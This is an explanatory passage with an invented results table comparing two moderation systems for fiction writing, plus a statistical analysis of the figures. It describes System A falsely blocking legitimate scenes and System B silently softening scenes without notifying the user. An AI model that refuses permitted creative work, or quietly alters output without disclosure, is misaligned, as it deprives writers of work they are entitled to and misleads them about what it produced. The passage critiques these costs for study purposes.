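Suppose a company tests two systems on 100 legitimate and 100 abusive projects of forty scenes each. System A blocks scenes it classifies as risky, while System B seldom refuses but softens such scenes without notifying the user. The figures in this table are invented.

| Result | No moderation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate scenes refused at first request | 0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
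| Planned scenes completed | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Legitimate books with no false block by scene 20 | 100 | 85 | 97 |
| Legitimate books with no false block by scene 40 | 100 | 70 | 94 |
| Plot facts kept, weighted by importance | 94% | 91% | 82% |
| Menace, from 1 to 7 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Moral ambiguity, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Average repair time per book | 0 hours | 1.5 hours | 4 hours |
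| Abusive projects that obtain a working method | 80 | 35 | 30 |

System B is five times better if judged only by refusals. But writers who use it lose more of their plots, spend longer on repairs and end up with a much weaker Ruddock. They finish as many scenes as writers working without moderation, so the share of scenes completed doesn't reveal the problem either.

System A's damage is easier to see and more concentrated. It refuses 40 of the 4,000 legitimate scenes, but its authors finish 80 fewer scenes than authors without moderation, so at least half of the missing scenes were never refused. The authors may have dropped those scenes because they depended on a refused one, or because they gave up on the book. Repair time also varies widely between books. If only the 30 books with false blocks needed repairs, those repairs averaged five hours each.

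The pairs of unmoderated drafts show how much menace can differ by chance. Suppose the difference between two such drafts has a standard deviation of 1 point. Across 100 pairs, the average difference then has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of 1/√100, or 0.1. System A's loss of 0.2 is twice the standard error, which is weak evidence of a small effect. System B's loss of 1.3 is 13 times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

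Without moderation, 80 of the 100 abusive projects succeed, so both systems prevent a lot of abuse. System B appears to stop five more than System A, but the test can't show which system is safer. The standard error of that difference is about 6.6 percentage points if the two sets of projects are independent. The company would need about 1,400 abusive projects for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 35% and 30%.
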